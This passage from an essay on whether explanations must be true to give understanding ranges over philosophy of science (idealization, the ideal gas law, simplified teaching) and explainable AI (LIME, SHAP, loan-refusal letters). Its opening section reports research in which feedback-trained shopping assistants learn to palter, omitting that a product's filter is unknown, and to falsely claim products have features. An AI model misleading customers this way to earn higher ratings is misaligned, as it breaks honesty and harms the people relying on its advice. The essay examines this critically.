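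In one of their examples, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The assistant's information showed that two models had the filter, at $302 and $363, but the listing for a third, at $268, didn't specify the filter type. At first the assistant correctly recommended the $302 model. After further training, it recommended the $268 model as "the cheapest option that may meet your requirement". That is true, but it leaves out that this model's filter type is unknown and that the $302 model certainly has a HEPA filter.

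The further training was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that evaluators rate highly. Across 1,200 shopping scenarios, it increased paltering by 57.8%, and more than 80% of the responses now received the top satisfaction rating. Paltering also became more harmful. On a measure of how well customers' choices served them, the estimated harm from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89, compared with 0.53 for claims without evidence.

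Plainly false claims also increased. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the rate at which Llama 3 8B, one of the trained models, claimed that the product had it rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% afterwards. The model's estimated beliefs changed much less than its claims, which suggests that it hadn't become confused about the products.

The shopping result is extreme. The same kind of training raised paltering by about 7.9% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios and by 4.1% on political questions. Llama 3.3 70B paltered in none of its answers to plain political questions, but in 19% when the prompt included a political viewpoint. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step increased its paltering by 11.5%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

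Another language model counted the instances of paltering, and its judgments matched those of most human participants in 70% of cases. The participants barely agreed with one another about what counts as paltering (0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This may be partly because they saw only the customer's question and the assistant's reply. Like customers, they would find it hard to recognize a misleading omission without knowing what the assistant had left out.

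There is another reason to be cautious about blaming the training. A different paper had argued that human feedback can unintentionally teach models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in that paper's code. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the claim. This doesn't refute Liang's results, which come from separate experiments. Mayne and colleagues also found that self-explanations from the Olmo 3 models became more useful to predictors over the later stages of training, which included training on preferences. The effect of training probably depends largely on what the evaluators reward. A web summary of *Machine Bullshit* recommends simulating the outcome of a conversation before anyone rates it, so that a reply can be marked down if it would leave the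 customer with the wrong vacuum cleaner.

Deception tests may miss omissions that nobody intended. Under the grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a response is deceptive only if there is a clear attempt to mislead, and shortening an answer or omitting irrelevant details doesn't count. That is a fair way to judge honesty, but an applicant who acts on an incomplete explanation loses the same time and money whether or not the omission was intended, so a low deception rate doesn't show that a model's explanations are safe to follow.

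### Whether to trust a model's account of itself

The case for self-explanations is that they are easy to produce, readable and informative on average, and that users can ask follow-up questions. A model's reported confidence in its answer also gives some indication of when its explanation will be less useful. In Mayne's study, explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when reported confidence was high and by 4.5 when it was low, although the high-confidence answers were no more likely to be correct.

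*From Plausible to Actionable* argues against relying on models' explanations of their own answers. A model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without a record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can change the answer, and so can removing a comma, so a single run is weak evidence. The argument about the missing record seems too strong if it means that models have no special information about themselves, because their own explanations did improve predictions more than explanations from other models. But the advantage was small, and an explanation written for one run may not apply to the next.

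The paper suggests treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. This suits a doctor who can check a suggested diagnosis against the patient's symptoms. It suits a refused borrower less well, because the borrower wants to know how the lender's system reached its decision, and a good argument for the refusal may have had little influence on that decision. The borrower also can't tell from an average gain across 7,000 questions whether the explanation they received is misleading.

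## Whether an explanation has to be true to give understanding

A true explanation can mislead people or leave them without understanding. Conversely, scientists and teachers often explain things with statements they know to be false, and their audiences appear to understand more afterwards. If so, a loan applicant might learn more from a rough and partly false account of a bank's system than from an accurate sentence about debt.

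### The ideal gas law

Much of the philosophical argument concerns one equation from school chemistry:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P of a gas to its volume V, amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. The law explains, for example, why a sealed can may burst in a fire. Physicists can derive it by assuming that molecules take up no space and neither attract nor repel one another. No real gas meets these assumptions, and philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealization.

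The falsehood in the ideal gas law matters more when the gas is compressed. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size and attraction of the molecules, gives 0.994 bar. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives 49.9 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 40.0, so the ideal gas law is about 25% too high.

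In *True Enough*, Elgin (2004) calls useful idealizations "felicitous falsehoods". They are useful because they exemplify a feature they share with the facts, much as a paint card shows a wall's colour without resembling the wall in any other way. The ideal gas is imaginary, but it shows how pressure depends on volume and temperature, and real gases at low density behave in nearly the same way.

Factivism is the view that understanding requires truth. Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, rejects it as too strict, since science relies on models that are not literally true. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, she still requires a person's commitments to be grounded in fact, respond to evidence and support further inferences. She adds that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealized models to understand how fluids behave. According to *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*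 (2022), this is because too much information hides the patterns that matter.

A factivist can reply that physicists don't need the false assumption. As Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, explains, they can start from an accurate description of the molecules and derive a longer equation:

PV / nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

B, C and the later coefficients allow for the forces between molecules. For the carbon dioxide above, the first correction is about −0.004 in 25 litres and −0.21 in half a litre. In a thin gas the corrections nearly vanish, which leaves the ideal gas law. So the truth behind the idealization is that forces between molecules hardly affect the pressure of a thin gas. Sullivan still sees a use for the idealization, because it separates what matters from what doesn't, a distinction the longer equation hides.

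The dispute is therefore about whether the false assumption is part of what a physicist understands. Moti Mizrahi and Jonathan Kvanvig allow some falsehoods but require the central claims to be true, a position that its critics call quasi-factivism. Insa Lawler takes the stricter view that the falsehoods are not even a peripheral part of what the physicist understands and only help the physicist to reach that understanding. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* similarly interprets Elgin's own work as giving the falsehoods only instrumental value.

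On the other side, *Non-Factive Understanding*, by Doyle, Egan and colleagues, says factivists must deny that a false claim can provide understanding of something when neither rejecting the claim nor replacing it with a more accurate one would provide better understanding. They think a derivation of the gas law is such a case. Kareem Khalifa, who co-wrote the paper, elsewhere treats understanding as knowledge of explanations, so a philosopher who wants to reduce understanding to knowledge can take either side.

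The requirement about replacement is the hardest to meet. Suppose a physicist replaces "the molecules do not interact" with "the molecules interact too little to matter here". The second claim is more accurate, and it also gives the physicist a reason not to use the law for the half-litre container. Defenders of Doyle's view could answer that physicists who use the idealization know its limits anyway. But then those physicists rely on a true belief about when the falsehood is safe to use. Lawler's view seems the most natural for experts, who never believed the assumption.

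### Core and periphery

Quasi-factivists need a way to tell central claims from peripheral ones. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a man who doesn't understand why his house burned down, because he thinks vandals did it when the cause was faulty wiring. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, contrasts this man with an engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is also false, strictly speaking, but it would be odd to conclude that the engineer can't understand the collapse.

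The number of false claims doesn't explain the difference. The man may be right about everything except the vandals, while the engineer's whole analysis rests on a gravitational force that, according to Einstein's theory, does not exist. A quasi-factivist could say that the core is how the collapse depended on the load and the steel, and that Newton's equations describe this almost perfectly. This is sensible, but it makes what counts as the core depend on which questions the engineer needs to answer.

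The same falsehood can therefore be peripheral to one question and central to another. The claim that the planets move around the Sun in circles does little harm to an explanation of why a year lasts as long as it does. But the Earth is about 5 million kilometres closer to the Sun in January than in July because its orbit is an ellipse, and the claim rules out that explanation.

The claim that the core of an explanation must be true also risks circularity. If philosophers first judge whether someone understands and then call any remaining falsehoods peripheral, no example could count against the claim. They can avoid this by choosing the what-if questions first and then checking which falsehoods change the answers. The landlord's explanation of the apartment fire would fail this check even though it was true, because readers couldn't use it to work out what would have happened in a lawful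 building.

### Simplified lessons

Schoolchildren are a harder case for factivists than physicists are, because the children may believe the falsehood. In *Helping others to understand*, Gaszczyk imagines Bill, a primary school teacher who tells his class that humans descended from apes. Bill knows that humans and the great apes share a common ancestor, but he thinks the children will follow the simpler version better. Many biologists would call that ancestor an ape too, so the mistake is to suggest that humans descended from apes like those alive today. Another teacher, Monica, uses Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus, although physicists have replaced it.

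Gaszczyk proposes a rule that a speaker should use a statement to explain something only if doing so puts the audience in a position to understand the thing being explained. Bill and Monica follow this rule. An expert who gave Bill's class a precise university lecture would break it, even if every sentence in the lecture were true.

The rule does not require speakers to believe what they say, either. Stella, a creationist, gives biology students an accurate account of evolution because she thinks it is her duty as a teacher. She is insincere, but her students still come to understand evolution. If she taught them creationism, she would break the rule, because creationism doesn't answer to the facts. Gaszczyk distinguishes Bill's falsehood from creationism using a test from Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers, who ask whether a theory yields correct predictions, practical applications and better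 science. Bill's pupils can correctly predict that humans resemble chimpanzees more than frogs.

Even so, his simplification will leave them unable to answer some questions. A child who thinks that humans descended from chimpanzees may wonder why there are still chimpanzees, and can't properly understand why without knowing that the two species share a common ancestor. A later teacher can correct the mistake, and Gaszczyk cites research suggesting that learning Bohr's model first may help students learn better models afterwards. Gaszczyk also advises against telling young pupils that a lesson is false, since it might confuse them. This is reasonable advice for a school, but a borrower who is refused a loan may receive only one letter, with no later explanation to correct it.

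Gaszczyk and A. Krogulska also tested whether people think such teachers are lying. In two experiments with about 240 people, half the participants read that a teacher simplified a topic to help the pupils, and half read that the teacher wanted to mislead them. In both versions, the lesson was the same and the teacher knew it was false. Participants said whether the teacher was lying and whether the teacher had explained the topic.

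| Lesson | "Lying", meant to help | "Lying", meant to mislead | "Explained", meant to help | "Explained", meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr's atom | 31.7% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 61.7% |
| Evolution | 43.3% | 78.3% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| Circular orbits | 56.7% | 89.8% | 90.0% | 66.1% |
| Newton's laws of motion | 36.7% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 74.6% |

The teacher's motive strongly affected whether people thought the teacher was lying. A third experiment, with 179 people, added a neutral answer and a version that gave no motive. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree that the teacher was lying) to 7 (strongly disagree), the averages were 2.88 for the misleading teacher, 4.08 for the helpful one and 4.29 for the one with no stated motive. People evidently assume that a teacher means well when they aren't told the motive.

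Most participants also agreed that the teacher had explained the topic, which counts against the idea that only truths can explain. This is weak evidence, though, because in everyday speech "she explained it" may mean only that she gave a talk about it. Most participants said that even the misleading teachers had explained the topic.

When the false explanation was that orbits are circular, more than half the participants called even the well-meaning teacher a liar. The researchers suggest this is because the teacher could easily have said the orbits are ellipses. People may excuse a false explanation only when the true one would be too hard to follow.

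### Approximate explanations of AI systems

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models after the fact. In 2019 she wrote that "explanations must be wrong", in a passage that Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*. If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere.

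This is a good argument about surrogate models meant to represent the whole system. But it shows only that a surrogate is wrong about something, and that error may not matter to a particular applicant. It also doesn't apply to single statements. "We would have approved you with $70,000 less debt" can be true without copying the bank's model.

The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts that surrogates are false and defends them as idealizations. The main example is LIME, which makes many altered copies of an application, runs the lender's model on each, and finds a weighted sum that imitates the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. The lender's model may work nothing like a weighted sum. Fleisher argues that the falsehood can still help in three ways familiar from science:

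- it makes the explanation simple enough to follow;
- it sets unimportant factors to zero, which marks them as unimportant;
- it removes even some factors that matter, so that people can concentrate on one pattern.

To study why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours, biologists model the bats as an infinite population that reproduces asexually. This is far from true, but it removes the effects of chance and shows how returning favours can benefit the bats in the long run. LIME has also had successes, such as revealing that one image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

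The snow example supports Fleisher, because a false model led people to a true and useful discovery. But setting a factor to zero to mark it as unimportant works only if readers know what the zero means. Physicists know that molecules do interact, but an applicant who sees a zero next to "age" will probably believe that the lender ignored it. Fleisher also admits that existing methods often disagree with one another, and claims only that there is no objection in principle to approximate explanations.

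### Sullivan's criteria

Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem and asks what makes an idealization successful. Her example of a failure is a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to track nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. At a nature reserve 10 kilometres from both a motorway and a farm, a model like this would attribute none of the nitrogen to the motorway. The institute later removed the limit because it caused the model to attribute too much of the pollution to farms.

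The ideal gas law distorts something that hardly affects the result, whereas the Dutch model distorted something that did. Sullivan takes this standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that an idealization should leave out or distort only what makes no difference. She builds it into four requirements for explanations of AI systems:

- The explanation has a purpose that suits the setting.
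- The kind of idealization suits that purpose, and there is a justification for using it.
- The method passes a test that reflects the values behind that kind of idealization.
- Users understand what the explanation is for and how limited it is.

For the third requirement, she suggests several tests. In the mapping test, the explanation must give the same output as the original model for every input. In the elimination test, researchers remove the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the model's decision stays the same. Weaker versions of these tests require the explanation to pass only with a certain probability, which might be enough for engineers looking for faults.

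Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP, the leading feature importance methods, fail. In one comparison, the best such method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and other researchers have built models in a way that hid the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. But Sullivan knew of no experiment that had carried out the elimination test, so she inferred that part of her conclusion from related weaknesses. Her conclusion also assumes that these methods are meant to idealize in Strevens's sense. They might work better as a group, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes, although several explanations at once can overwhelm users.

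Supporters of counterfactual methods say the results can't be false, because they come from the model itself. Sullivan replies that choosing which results to report is itself a way of idealizing the model. The software may treat debt and savings as independent if the purpose is to understand a model that does the same, but not if the purpose is to advise an applicant, as the case of paying debt out of savings showed. Most methods for giving advice fail because they don't try to represent such links, though she thinks a probabilistic method by Karimi and colleagues might pass.

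### Applying the criteria to a true explanation

The bank that tells the 65-year-old only about debt says nothing false, but it breaks Strevens's rule by leaving out age, which made a difference. So in principle, Sullivan's criteria cover misleading omissions as well as distortions.

However, this explanation can pass the elimination test. In the invented scoring model, the applicant gets 2, 5 and 4 points for age, debt and income, the averages are 5, 9 and 7, and the threshold is 18. One way to remove an input is to replace it with its average.

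| Explanation | Inputs replaced by the average | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your debt" | Age and income | 5 + 5 + 7 = 17 | Still refused |
| "Your age" | Debt and income | 2 + 9 + 7 = 18 | Approved |

The debt explanation passes the test, and the refusal also stands when only age or only income is replaced. The age explanation fails, even though the bank would have approved the same applicant if they had been seven years younger. The test shows whether the named factor is enough for a refusal when the others are average, but not whether changing an omitted factor could have reversed the decision.

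The mapping test catches the omission. A model that used only debt could not explain why the bank approved this applicant ten years ago with the same debt. The surrogate that replaced ethnicity with district would pass the mapping test on the lender's past data, but the elimination test would expose it. Sullivan suspects that a method may need to pass both tests, and these two cases support her.

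Sullivan's other requirements have more effect on what applicants infer. She would allow a bank to leave out the main reason if it presented the debt statement as advice and made clear that the statement did not explain the decision. It is doubtful that applicants would take in such a label, because the people in Xuan's first study recognized what an accurate explanation left open less than 30% of the time. Even an applicant who understood the label wouldn't learn that age had counted. Sullivan's criteria rule out this letter only if someone first decides that its purpose should include helping applicants contest the refusal.

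### Understanding as success in use

Páez would judge explanations by what people can do with them. On this view, someone understands a system if they can use what they know about it successfully, for instance to answer what-if questions, fix the system or exploit it. An explanation therefore doesn't have to be true, only true enough for the task. Páez also holds that users must know where a simplified model breaks down, whereas Gaszczyk advises the opposite for young pupils.

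With this approach, we can show that the debt explanation is misleading without defining its core, because an applicant who relies on it will misjudge the effect of age. As with simulatability, though, the result depends on which questions we ask.

Páez expects simplified models of the whole system to help people more than individual counterfactuals do. A 2021 experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, which Páez cites, only partly supports this. People who saw rules became better at identifying the factor behind a system's advice, while people who saw counterfactuals did not, but neither group became better at predicting the system's advice in new situations.

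Still, a false rule can serve the applicant better than the true sentence about debt. Suppose the bank says it approves anyone with at least 14 points for age and debt together. That is false, because the bank also counts income. But the rule correctly predicts the refusal and the approval ten years ago. It also correctly predicts that the applicant would be approved if they were seven years younger or owed $70,000 less. It fails when income changes enough to affect the decision. A 65-year-old who paid off $70,000 and then retired on a lower income would meet the rule but be refused on applying again.
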